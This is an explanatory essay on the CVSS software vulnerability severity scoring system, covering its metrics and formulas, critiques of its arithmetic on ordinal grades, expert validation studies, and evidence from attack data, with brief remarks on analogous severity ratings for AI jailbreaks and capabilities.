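# What critiques of software vulnerability severity scores teach about rating AI risks

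## What is a severity score, and what does it claim to measure?

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a public standard for rating software vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that let an attacker read, change or shut down something they shouldn't be able to reach. It gives each vulnerability a score from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most severe. Version 1 came out in February 2005. Software vendors, security teams, the payment-card industry and parts of the US government now use the scores, and researchers have criticised them for nearly as long as they have existed. These criticisms now matter outside software security, because AI developers and standards groups have begun to write severity ratings for AI systems and have openly modelled some of them on CVSS. Whether the new ratings share the faults of CVSS depends partly on how CVSS scores are produced and what the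 system's makers meant by them.

### From discovery to the patch queue

The person who first notices the flaw may be an engineer at the vendor (the company that makes the product), an outside researcher or an attacker. A finder who wants the flaw fixed will usually tell the vendor privately. A CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation with permission to assign CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, then gives the flaw a number that everybody can use to refer to it and publishes a short public record. Many of these authorities are themselves vendors, according to the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*. Where the vendor has no numbering authority, MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research corporation, typically assigns the number.

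In *Prioritizing patching*, a guide from the security company Sophos, Wixey works through the score for one such record, CVE-2023-30063. An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network with a simple attack that needs no account on the system and no click from a victim. A successful attacker can read everything the flawed component holds, but can't alter data or stop the service. An analyst enters each of these judgements as a value on a short form, and the CVSS formula turns the values into a score, here 7.5, which counts as High. FIRST, the US-based non-profit that owns the standard, writes the scoring rules and leaves the scoring of particular flaws to vendors and analysts. It requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish the string of values behind it, so that others can check the calculation.

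Most people look up scores in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. Until April 2026, its analysts aimed to examine every CVE and add their own score, even if the numbering authority had already supplied one. NIST (2026) gave up that aim after submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog that had built up since early 2024 kept growing. NIST now works first on CVEs that meet certain criteria and no longer routinely adds a second score where the submitter gave one. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the year's count had passed 100,000 by mid-November. One effect of NIST's change is that more scores will come only from the company whose product has the flaw. That company knows the product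 best, but it also has a reason to prefer a low number.

In the last step, the security team at an organization that runs the software finds out which CVEs affect its machines and queues them for fixing, often in order of severity. Determinate Systems, which distributes software packages, publishes its queue in the *Determinate Secure Packages CVE Remediation Dashboard* (2026). It gives itself 7 days to fix a Critical flaw, 15 days for a High one, 45 for a Medium and 90 for a Low, so a flaw like CVE-2023-30063 would have to be fixed within 15 days. On August 27, 2026, it was tracking 1,015 CVEs, of which 100 were Critical and 416 were High, so just over half the queue was in the top two categories.

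### What goes into the number

CVSS sorts its questions, called metrics, into groups. The base metrics describe the flaw itself, and FIRST intends the answers to hold over time and for every user. Some cover how hard the attack is: whether it works across a network or needs physical access to the machine, whether the attacker must already have an account, and whether a victim has to do something. The others cover damage to confidentiality (whether the attacker can read data), integrity (whether they can change it) and availability (whether they can stop the system working).

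Threat metrics describe what attackers are currently doing. Earlier versions called this group "temporal" and had three metrics. Version 4.0 has one, Exploit Maturity, for which the analyst states whether attacks using the flaw have occurred, whether someone has shown that an attack is possible, or whether there are no reports of either. Environmental metrics describe one organisation's own systems. Wixey's example is a program that by default asks for no password. Its base score reflects that an attacker needs no account, but an organisation that has put the program behind a password can enter that fact and get a lower score. Version 4.0 also has a supplemental group, on matters such as whether attackers can automate the attack, which adds information but does not change the score.

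The designers expected users to go through all of this. According to Cisco's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Q & A*, the score after environmental adjustment is the final one, and organisations should use it to set their priorities. Most users, however, see only the base score. NVD analysts fill in just the base metrics, as the agency explains in *Vulnerability Metrics*, and Wixey found that temporal metrics rarely appear in vulnerability databases. Nobody outside an organisation can fill in its environmental metrics.

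Under FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), threat and environmental metrics left blank take the values that assume the highest severity. A version 4.0 score is thus calculated by default as if attacks were already under way, so news about real attacks can lower it or leave it unchanged but can't raise it. Similarly, when a vendor announces a flaw without giving details, NVD analysts score it 10.0.

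FIRST also divides the scale into five bands named None (0), Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0). Under version 2, the NVD used only three bands, and High covered everything from 7.0 up. The scale has 101 possible values, but a deadline usually depends on the band. For a team that ties deadlines like those of Determinate Systems to the CVSS bands, a score of 7.0 instead of 6.9 cuts the time allowed from 45 days to 15.

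### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, likelihood is how probable the harm is, and risk combines the two. Red Hat's *Why CVSS does not equal risk* uses the example of a loose rug, which can be extended to show the difference. Suppose a person who trips on the rug is liable to break a wrist, which is the severity. If the rug lies in a hallway that a family crosses forty times a day, a fall is fairly likely sooner or later. If it lies in a locked spare room, a fall is very unlikely, though the injury would be just as bad. Someone with time to nail down only one rug should start with the hallway, but a severity score can't guide that choice because it is the same for both rugs.

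A CVSS base score rates what follows if an attack works and the reasonable worst case comes about. Wixey points out that it assumes the attacker has already found the vulnerability. The NVD states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." FIRST added a similar warning to version 3.1 of the standard, and explained in the accompanying *User Guide* (2019) that people had raised concerns about base scores being used where a full risk assessment was needed. It advised adding information about current threats and the user's own environment, and preferably using a broader risk assessment that includes factors CVSS leaves out.

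Earlier CVSS documents were less clear about the difference between severity and risk. *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0* (Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, 2007) opened by describing IT managers who must work out which vulnerabilities "pose the greatest risk" and fix those, and it offered CVSS as the solution. Wixey found that "risk" appears 21 times in the version 2 specification and "severity" three times, while in version 4.0 "risk" appears three times and "severity" 41. A word count is crude evidence, and the 2007 guide did cover all the metric groups, which together come closer to measuring risk than the base score alone. Still, the guide's introduction gave early users reason to read a CVSS score as a risk score.

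The score also became a compliance requirement in September 2007, when the payment-card industry wrote version 2 into its data security standard. Merchants who process card payments must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more (Medium or above). As FIRST describes the rule, it depends on the score, whether or not anyone is attacking the flaw.

Defenders of CVSS blame uses like this one. In CyberScoop's *Infosec pros*, Pete Allor of Red Hat complains that NIST scores flaws on limited knowledge and assumes the worst, and that regulators and auditors then treat the result as a blanket score and demand a fix for everything above some level. He blames "blind faith" in a single number. Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation, who helped create CVSS, describes it more modestly as a way to capture the properties of vulnerabilities systematically. That fairly describes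 what the standard now claims, but it doesn't much help a merchant whose auditor wants every flaw scored 4.0 or higher fixed.

### What each version was meant to fix

Before CVSS, vendors rated flaws on their own scales, so a manager with products from several vendors could not compare the ratings. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, introduced a common scale in 2004 and asked FIRST to maintain it in 2005 (The Daily Swig, *Behind the scenes at the world’s most popular security vulnerability scoring system*, 2019). The first version went into use without wide peer review, and Reid, Mell and Scarfone concede in *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* (2007) that users soon reported significant problems.

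Two of those three, Peter Mell and Karen Scarfone of NIST, had tested the system by scoring a large set of vulnerabilities with it. Mell and Scarfone (2007), in *Improving the Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, judged it useful but found deficiencies that limited its ability to measure impact. The version 2 history quotes several of NIST's objections. One concerned worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. Version 1 lowered a vulnerability's score if the attack code was hard to write, even after somebody had written and released it. Of two vulnerabilities that major worms were already exploiting, the one with the harder-to-write worm would score lower, although the difficulty of writing a worm makes no difference to the damage it does. NIST also objected that version 1 gave a loss of availability too much weight relative to a loss of confidentiality, since a crashed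 service can usually be restored but a data leak can't be undone. NIST also saw scores pile up at 7, perhaps partly because analysts avoided claiming that a flaw gave an attacker full control of a machine unless that was clear. Steve Christey, who analysed CVE entries for the revision, found serious flaws with scores as low as 2.3.

Version 2, released in June 2007, dealt with some of this. Its definition of attack complexity left out the work of writing the code, and the revisers rebuilt the equation to spread the scores out. They also agreed that confidentiality and integrity deserved more weight than availability, but the final equation weighted all three equally. Scarfone and Mell (2009) scored a large set of recent vulnerabilities under both versions and concluded that the revision had met its goals. They also found that some changes had complicated scoring while barely affecting the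 results, and that the changes had unintended effects on organisations that set their priorities mainly by score.

Critics of CVSS version 2 complained mainly about its coarse categories and vague instructions. The consultancy Risk Based Security set out these complaints in a 2013 open letter, which Flashpoint's *Understanding CVSSv2 and CVSSv3* summarises. Version 3.0, released in June 2015, added features including a metric called Scope, for flaws that let an attacker break out of one component into another, such as from a virtual machine into its host computer. Version 3.1, released in June 2019, added no metrics and mostly clarified the text, including the warning about risk.

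Critics of version 3.1 still found the scale too coarse and a poor fit for health, human safety and industrial control systems, according to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). Version 4.0, released in November 2023, has a metric for physical harm to people and replaces the formula with a table built on experts' rankings. It also labels each score by the metrics used: CVSS-B for base metrics alone, CVSS-BT for base and threat metrics, CVSS-BE for base and environmental metrics, and CVSS-BTE for all three. FIRST hoped the labels would remind people that the base score is only part of CVSS. The labels show which metrics a score leaves out, but somebody still has to supply them, and the NVD, which now supports version 4.0, still assesses only the base metrics.

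### Two kinds of AI rating

Some AI ratings apply to a single finding, as a CVSS score applies to a single vulnerability. The finding may be a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, or a flaw in an AI agent, a system that uses a model to carry out tasks with some independence. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with partners to draft a scale for jailbreaks called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The software-security non-profit OWASP has a scale for agents called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS).

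Other ratings, such as the capability levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, apply to a whole model and concern what it can do. These levels serve as capability thresholds, points at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards because a model's abilities have become dangerous enough to need them. CVSS has no direct counterpart, since it rates individual flaws and not the product that contains them.

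## Is it valid to add and multiply severity grades?

CVSS scorers answer in words, such as Network or Local for the route of the attack and None, Low or High for the damage. In version 3.1, a table turns each word into a weight, and a formula multiplies and adds the weights. Critics argue that answers given as words don't justify this arithmetic. Their argument is also relevant to AI ratings, since AIVSS starts from a CVSS score and CJS adds up points. This section focuses on CVSS because its formula is public and people have argued over it for years.

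### Four types of scale

In the 1940s the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales of measurement into four types according to the arithmetic they allow. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives everyday examples. A nominal scale sorts things into kinds, such as apples and pears. An ordinal scale also puts them in order, like places in a race, which don't show how far apart the runners finished. An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, also has fixed distances between values, so it makes sense to subtract them. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one thing twice as heavy as another.

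One way to test a claim about measurements is to change the units and see whether it stays true. A 20-kilogram sack weighs twice as much as a 10-kilogram sack, whether they are weighed in kilograms or pounds. But a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because in Fahrenheit the same days are at 68 and 50. An ordinal scale has no units, so its steps can be labeled with any numbers that keep the order, and changing those numbers can change which average is higher. Suppose a mail server has one Critical flaw and one Low flaw, and a web server has two Medium flaws. If Low, Medium, High and Critical count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the mail server averages 2.5 and the web server 2. If they count as 1, 5, 6 and 7, the mail server averages 4 and the web server 5. Both sets of numbers keep the grades in the same order, but the mail server is worse under the first and the web server is worse under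 the second.

Adding or multiplying ordinal grades is flawed because the result depends on which numbers somebody chose for the grades. The damage grades in CVSS are ordinal. Low means some loss and High means total loss, so High is worse, but the definitions don't fix how much worse.

### The version 3.1 formula

These are the weights for a flaw whose damage stays within the component that contains it (in CVSS terms, its Scope is Unchanged):

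| Metric | Grades and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85, Adjacent network 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), each | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combines them as follows:

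Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, with a ceiling of 10, rounded up to the next tenth

If the impact is zero, so is the score. The expression in square brackets has the same form as the formula for the chance that at least one of three independent accidents happens. The weights are not probabilities, but the form is convenient because each further kind of damage adds less than it would alone, and the total can't exceed 1.

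The worst flaw that these weights allow is easy to attack over the network, needs no account and no victim's help, and causes total loss of all three kinds. Its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44), or 5.87, and its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. They add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. This combination of ratings was the most common among the 73,446 CVEs that had a version 3.1 score in the NVD in January 2021, accounting for 9,979 of them, or about 14%, according to *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022).

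The formula is stranger for flaws that let an attacker break out into another component. The weights for required privileges go up, and the whole sum is multiplied by 1.08. The formula also subtracts 0.02 from the damage figure, raises the result to the 15th power, multiplies it by 3.25 and takes that off the impact. This term changes the score by less than a thousandth of a point if the flaw exposes all data but does nothing else. If confidentiality, integrity and availability are all totally lost, it takes 0.61 off the impact. The worst such flaw still comes to 10.7, which is capped at 10. Mell and colleagues note that the specification doesn't explain the 15th power or any of the constants.

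### What happens when a weight changes

A remote flaw in the same NVD data is easy for anyone to exploit over the network without an account, but it does only Low damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A local flaw requires an ordinary user account on the machine and does High damage to all three. The remote flaw scores 3.37 + 3.89 = 7.26, which rounds up to 7.3. The local flaw scores 5.87 + 1.83, which is 7.71 before the parts are rounded and becomes 7.8. A team that works from the highest score down fixes the local flaw first.

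Raising the weight for Low damage from 0.22 to 0.30 keeps the grades in the same order, since Low still lies between None (0) and High (0.56). The local flaw has no Low damage, so it stays at 7.8. The remote flaw rises to 8.2 after rounding up, which puts it above the local flaw. A weight of 0.27 is enough to reverse their order. Both kinds of flaw are ordinary, with 205 CVEs in the data having the first combination and 4,378 having the second. An analyst can't tell from the word "Low" which weight is right, so the order of the two flaws depends on the designers' choice of weight.

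The grades also don't determine whether to add or multiply. Suppose a flaw gives an attacker total control, but only if the attacker has physical access to the machine and an administrator's account, manages a difficult attack and gets a victim to help. The CVSS formula adds the flaw's exploitability of 0.12 to its impact of 5.87, for a score of 6.0. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet easily read some of the data scores 5.3. If the formula multiplied impact by exploitability, the second flaw would score 5.5 and the first 0.7. Risk analysts usually multiply harm by likelihood. The exploitability figure isn't a likelihood, so a defender of CVSS can reasonably refuse to do the same, but no principle supports adding either.

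Even the distance between two grades of a single metric varies from flaw to flaw. Manion (2017) points out in *Desperately Seeking Severity* that Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that exposed the memory of web servers, had a base score of 5.0 under version 2 and 7.5 under version 3. Its confidentiality grade changed from Partial to High. Had analysts graded it Low under version 3, it would have scored 5.3, so the step from Low to High added 2.2 points. In a flaw that already destroys integrity and availability, the same step adds 0.4, from 9.4 to 9.8. Such diminishing returns may well be sensible, since an attacker who already controls a machine can do less additional damage, but a user who sees only the score doesn't know they are part of the design.

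Many combinations of grades also share a score. The version 3.1 base form allows 2,592 combinations, and the scale has 101 values. The 96 combinations that involve no damage score 0.0, and the other 2,496 all score at least 1.6, so they share at most 85 values. For example, three different flaws can each score 7.5: one that lets anyone on the network read all the data, one that lets anyone alter all of it, and one that lets anyone crash the service. A difficult attack that needs a victim's help and then gives total control can also score 7.5. These four combinations covered 9,436 CVEs in the 2021 data. Ties are legitimate in a ranking, and the published string of grades shows the differences, but anyone who sorts by the score loses them.

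### The Software Engineering Institute's critique

In December 2018, Jonathan Spring, Art Manion and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published *Towards Improving CVSS*. They knew the system well, since the institute is home to CERT/CC, a team that coordinates responses to newly found vulnerabilities, and Manion sat on the CVSS Special Interest Group, the committee at FIRST that maintains the standard. Much of the paper criticized the use of base scores as risk scores, which FIRST itself warns against, and the rest criticized the formula.

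Their main criticism was that the formula treats ordinal grades as ratio quantities. Adding "fastest" to "fastest" is meaningless, they wrote, and relabeling "fastest" as 1 doesn't help. They wanted evidence, of any kind, that the formula as a whole was sound, not an explanation of why low attack complexity is 0.77 rather than 0.81 or why the power is the 15th rather than the 14th. FIRST had not published how the committee ranked its starting set of vulnerabilities or how it decided the relative importance of the metrics, which different users might decide differently. Since the formula broke the rules for ordinal data, the critics argued, the burden of proof was on its makers.

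*Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021), a later journal article by the same group, points out that a table of weights sets more than the spacing between Low and High within one metric. It also sets an exchange rate between unrelated metrics, so that a given loss of confidentiality is worth a certain amount of attack difficulty. An analyst who picks a grade for each metric accepts that rate, probably without knowing it exists.

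Manion was blunter in public. In TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, he called the mathematics "sort of tortuous" and said that even the committee hadn't kept a good written account of how it arrived there. In his 2017 slides, he described the method as experts ranking severity first and then creating "math to fit". In a 2019 talk to specialists in industrial control systems, *Modifying CVSS for ICS and Other Meaningful Uses* (Manion, 2019), he presented a mock procedure for improving any CVSS score, which always gives 11: round the score, double it, add 9, subtract 3, halve it, subtract the rounded score and add 8. On the next slide, he advised replacing CVSS rather than modifying or using it.

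One of his complaints goes too far, however. He told TechTarget that someone who runs a safety-critical system, and would much rather lose secrets than have the system stop, can't change the balance because the equation fixes it. That is true of the base score. But the environmental formula that NIST publishes multiplies each damage weight by a factor that depends on how much the organisation cares about that kind of damage, 1.5 for a High requirement and 0.5 for a Low one. With a High requirement for availability and a Low one for confidentiality, the flaw that crashes the service rises from 7.5 to 9.3, and the flaw that exposes all the data falls from 7.5 to 5.7. Few people make this adjustment, because most stop at the base score. It is also more arithmetic on grades, and the choice of 1.5 and 0.5 is equally unjustified.

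Bruce Monroe of Intel, who took part in the committee's work, wrote on a security mailing list that several members had given feedback on the 2018 paper. He granted that some elements of CVSS are subjective and said that government bodies which treat the score as risk need better education. His reply answers the complaint about misuse but not the one about data types. The consultant Wim Remes, whose message appears in the same exchange in Groves's *Re: CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019), took a middle position that has held up well. He considered the numbers ordinal, and therefore "fine for ranking vulnerability, but horrible to perform math on".

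### Averages and risk matrices

If Remes is right, most spreadsheet calculations with CVSS scores are invalid, though they are common. *A Suite of Metrics for Calculating the Most Significant Security Relevant Software Flaw Types* (2020) describes how the official 2019 list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software error ranked each kind by its frequency and the mean CVSS score of its CVEs. The list guides what programmers learn to avoid, and its order depends partly on differences between scores that nobody has shown to be meaningful.

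A similar problem arises when a product has many components, each with its own vulnerabilities. According to *Gotta Catch 'em All* (2023), there is no widely accepted way to combine their scores, and the common methods are the mean, the maximum or some mixture. The maximum uses only the order of the scores, so it is valid on an ordinal scale. But it ignores how many other flaws there are, so a product with one 9.8 would get the same score as a product with fifty. With a simple sum, several minor flaws that nobody can exploit may add up to what looks like a serious one.

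Engineers in other fields have had this argument about the risk matrix, a grid with grades of frequency along one side, grades of harm along the other and a rating in each cell. Krisper takes an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox, a leading critic of the method. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The US military's MIL-STD-882C matrix arguably puts both in the highest frequency class. It classes the ounce as negligible harm, which gives a rating of Medium, and the ten pounds as marginal or critical harm, which gives a rating of High. But over a week the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds and the second leaks ten, so the matrix ranks them in the wrong order.

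Krisper finds the same practice in failure mode and effects analysis, a method for finding weak points in products. Its users grade severity on a scale from 1 to 10 that runs from annoyances to safety failures, then multiply that grade by others to get a "risk priority number". One of the other grades measures how easy the fault is to detect, so a hazard can rank much lower because it is easy to detect, even though it would do just as much harm.

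Adding grades can be meaningful, as Krisper's account of car safety shows. Under the standard ISO 26262, engineers grade a hazard for severity, for exposure and for how well the driver can control it, and the sum of the grades determines a safety level. These scales are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each step up multiplies the underlying quantity. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities, so the sum has a mathematical basis that a sum of Lows and Highs lacks. However, the boundaries between grades can be unclear. Exposure grade 2 covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and grade 3 covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more, so it is unclear where something that happens six times a year belongs. According to Krisper, moving a borderline case from the highest safety level to the next one down can halve the work of developing the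 product.

Krisper concludes that analysts should give up matrices and estimate actual quantities, with ranges to express their uncertainty. That is good advice for fuel leaks, because fuel can be measured in pounds. Cox had a quantity to check the matrix against, and so could show that it was wrong. The severity of a software flaw has no such unit, so no one can show by measurement whether 0.22 is the right weight for Low.

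### NIST's test against expert opinion

The most serious defence of the formula avoids this objection by testing whether its scores match what experts think, without trying to justify the weights. Peter Mell of NIST, whose name is on the version 2 guide, worked on it with Spring, the lead author of the critique, and 11 other members of the CVSS committee.

First, Mell and colleagues explain how the version 3 formula came about, which answers some of the questions from 2018. Between 2014 and 2015, committee members graded a set of real vulnerabilities as Low, MedLow, MedHigh, High or Critical. Vulnerabilities graded Low, High or Critical were meant to score within the band of that name, while the two middle grades had no band of their own, which left some freedom in scoring them. The committee then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put every vulnerability in the right band.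 They couldn't find one that always did, so the specification allows an "acceptable deviation" of 0.5 points beyond the band's edge. The underlying data remain unpublished, so nobody outside can repeat the exercise.

For the new test, Mell and colleagues took the 66 most common combinations of grades, which covered 90% of the scored CVEs. Twelve committee members, including Spring, compared the combinations in pairs on a five-point scale from "much less severe" to "much more severe". They were asked to judge by their own opinion rather than by remembered scores. The task took 3.5 hours on average. One expert rated the worst flaws as the mildest. The researchers noticed because that ranking differed from the others on 82% of pairs, and they reversed it after checking with the participant.

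After the correction, two experts still disagreed on 22.5% of pairs on average, and on 14.4% they took opposite views of which was worse. One expert, who had finished in 43 minutes, repeated the task more carefully and disagreed with the earlier attempt on 27.9% of pairs. A voting procedure merged the 12 rankings into one, counting a vote for "more" and a vote for "less" together as one vote for "equal". The merged ranking sorted the 66 combinations into 16 levels.

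The researchers then looked for the scores closest to the official ones that still fitted the merged ranking. The official scores were 0.13 points away on average, and when the researchers instead minimised the largest gap, none was more than 0.40 away. All but one of the 66 combinations were in the severity band that the experts' ranking implied. The exception was a flaw that an administrator on a neighbouring network could use to take full control, which scored 6.8 (Medium) where the ranking implied 7.2 (High). Mell and colleagues concluded that people can use the equation as an "opaque box" without understanding how it works.

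This answers the charge that the weights are arbitrary. If experts consistently put the local flaw above the remote one, then 0.22 is a better weight for Low than 0.30, whatever the word means. But the test is weaker than the figure of 0.13 suggests. The experts gave only an order with a few rough distances. Many sets of scores fit such an order, and the researchers picked the one nearest to CVSS. A maximum gap of 0.40 also doesn't settle the order of close pairs. Within that limit, the remote flaw's 7.3 could move up to 7.7 and the local flaw's 7.8 down to 7.4, so either one could come first. Mell and colleagues tested only the official weights and didn't examine the 2,430 rarer combinations.

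The experts also maintain CVSS, so years of working with the scores probably influenced their opinions. A group of hospital engineers might have ranked the 66 differently. The study's stated aim was only to measure how well the equation captures the maintainers' views.

Mell and colleagues accept most of the critics' argument about arithmetic on severity grades. They agree that such mathematics is "invalid in most cases" and that the formula was developed opaquely. They defend the scores only as a way to rank vulnerabilities. On that reading, a team can fix a 9.8 before a 7.5, but it can't validly average the two or report that its average severity fell by 10% this quarter.

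### Version 4.0 and the order of experts

Version 4.0 of the standard, released a year later, started from the experts' order. The metrics that affect the score have about 15 million possible combinations, too many for anyone to rank, so FIRST grouped them into 270 sets of similar severity. Experts compared examples from the sets, and FIRST worked out an order from their comparisons. Experts also decided where in that order to put the borders between Low, Medium, High and Critical. A lookup table now gives each set its score, and a small adjustment separates the combinations within a set. Version 4.0 no longer uses the table of weights for Low and High or the 15th power.

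This fixes the fault in the flip example, because there is no longer a single weight for Low damage, so changing it slightly can't reverse the ranking of two flaws. Instead, the experts had to decide directly which group was worse. FIRST has also published the method, which addresses much of the complaint about secrecy.

The final number is still a rank. *CRESS* (2026) describes the new method as enumerating an order from 0 to 10, so the gap between a 6.0 and a 7.0 reflects how many sets lie between them and where the band borders fall. The gap doesn't measure how much worse the 7.0 is, so averaging scores makes no more sense than before. CERT/CC's own software for version 4.0 omits the numerical score and reports only the band.

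The old arithmetic is still in use. Version 3 was the most widely used version in 2025, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), and new schemes continue to copy its arithmetic. CRESS, a severity score for attacks in which someone takes hardware apart to learn how it works, follows version 3's pattern of weights and sums. Its designers chose that pattern because they found it intuitive, though they noted that version 4.0 had moved away from it.

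Both replies rest on expert judgement because, as NIST (2022) explained in the draft of its study, ground truth for CVSS "has not been available". The committee's opinion has to be used instead. That opinion can show that a formula does what its makers intended, but not that flaws with high scores do more damage or that attackers use them more often, because the experts might agree with one another and be wrong. Researchers have since compared the scores with records of real attacks, a test that doesn't depend on the committee's opinion.

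## Do severity scores predict which vulnerabilities are attacked?

A score has predictive validity if it predicts the outcome people use it to predict. A team that fixes its 9.8s before its 5.3s assumes that attackers would do more harm through the 9.8s, which depends partly on which flaws attackers will use at all. Security companies can help answer that question because their products detect and record attacks on customers' machines. Since at least 2012, researchers have compared CVSS scores with those records. They count a vulnerability as exploited in the wild if somebody used it in a real attack, not just in a test showing that an attack could work.

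### Effort, coverage and efficiency

Suppose a company knows of 10,000 vulnerabilities and attackers will exploit 500 of them. The company has a fairly good rule for choosing what to fix, which flags 80% of the vulnerabilities that attackers will exploit and passes over 80% of the rest.

| | Exploited | Not exploited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 1,900 | 2,300 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 7,600 | 7,700 |
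| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Effort is the share of all vulnerabilities that the rule flags for fixing, here 23%. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the rule flags, here 400 out of 500, or 80%. Efficiency is the share of flagged vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, here 400 out of 2,300, or 17%.

So 83% of the alarms are false, even though the rule is right four times out of five. This happens because the base rate, the share of all vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, is low. At a base rate of 5%, there are 19 unexploited vulnerabilities for every exploited one, so a 20% error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. If attackers exploited half of all vulnerabilities, the same rule would have an efficiency of 80%. If they exploited 2%, its efficiency would be 7.5%.

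A rule with low efficiency may therefore still be useful, and the fair comparison is with chance. A company that picked 2,300 vulnerabilities at random would expect an efficiency of 5% and a coverage of 23%. The rule does 3.5 times as well on both. The two ratios always match, because each compares the number of exploited vulnerabilities the rule flags with the number that random picking would flag. Overall accuracy is a poor guide. *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) used data in which attackers had exploited 5.5% of vulnerabilities, so a company that fixed nothing would have been right about 94.5% of them.

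### A method from research on smoking

Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci, then both at the University of Trento, noticed that nobody had checked CVSS extensively against attack data. They built the datasets for this check in *A Preliminary Analysis of Vulnerability Scores for Attacks in Wild* (2012), ran the full test in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), and published a journal version, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014).

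The NVD supplied 49,599 vulnerabilities. Exploit-DB, a public archive where researchers post code that demonstrates an attack, covered 8,122. The pair also listed 114 vulnerabilities that black-market sellers had bundled into more than 90 exploit kits, which are websites that probe a visitor's computer for flaws and infect it through any they find. Their record of real attacks came from public data from the antivirus company Symantec, whose products had detected attacks on 1,277 vulnerabilities.

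Symantec had recorded attacks on 76% of the vulnerabilities in exploit kits, 4% of those with public exploit code that were not in a kit, and 2% of those with neither. Severity scores looked much less informative than inclusion in a kit. Of the vulnerabilities that Symantec had seen attackers use, 52% scored below 9 and 21% scored below 6.

Raw counts like these can mislead, though. Symantec may have had no reason to watch for attacks on an obscure program, and it may have detected attacks better in some years than in others. Medical researchers faced a similar problem in the 1950s when they studied smoking and lung cancer. They matched patients who had the disease with similar people who didn't, then looked back at how many in each group had smoked.

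Allodi and Massacci ran a case-control study, the method used to link smoking to cancer, with real attacks in the place of cancer and high scores in the place of smoking. For each vulnerability in Symantec's record of attacks, they drew a similar one at random from each of the other datasets. They noted whether it scored 6 or more and whether it was also in Symantec's record. They repeated the sampling 400 times and took the median counts. The main test matched vulnerabilities by their grades for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Other versions also took account of the product and the year.

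| Vulnerabilities drawn from | Attacked, among those scoring 6 or more | Attacked, among those scoring below 6 | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole NVD | 48 of 960 (5.0%) | 4 of 289 (1.4%) | 3.5 points |
| Exploit-DB | 104 of 878 (11.8%) | 3 of 235 (1.3%) | 10.5 points |
| Exploit kits | 76 of 93 (81.7%) | 2 of 10 (20.0%) | 61.7 points |

They called the difference "risk reduction" and compared it with the 43% reduction that a study of car crashes had credited to seat belts. They concluded that fixing a vulnerability just because of its CVSS score reduces risk negligibly. Also considering whether public exploit code exists helps somewhat, and considering whether the vulnerability is included in an exploit kit reduces risk about as much as wearing a seat belt.

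The seat-belt comparison is unfair to CVSS. The 43% is the proportion of deaths that belts prevent, whereas Allodi and Massacci subtracted one percentage from another, and a low base rate keeps such a difference small. Even the rule in the invented example, which is right four times out of five, would get only 16 points. In proportional terms, vulnerabilities in the NVD sample that scored 6 or more were 3.6 times as likely to be attacked as the rest. Allodi and Massacci's conclusion about patching still holds at this threshold. Fixing everything that scored 6 or more meant fixing 77% of the sample to cover 92% of the attacked vulnerabilities, and fixing the same number at random would have covered about 77%.

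The 61.7-point figure is the difference that the score makes among vulnerabilities already in exploit kits, and it rests on just ten low-scoring ones. The published margin of error is zero only because the kit list was so short that every sample included all of it. The contrast between 76% and 2% is better evidence that kits matter.

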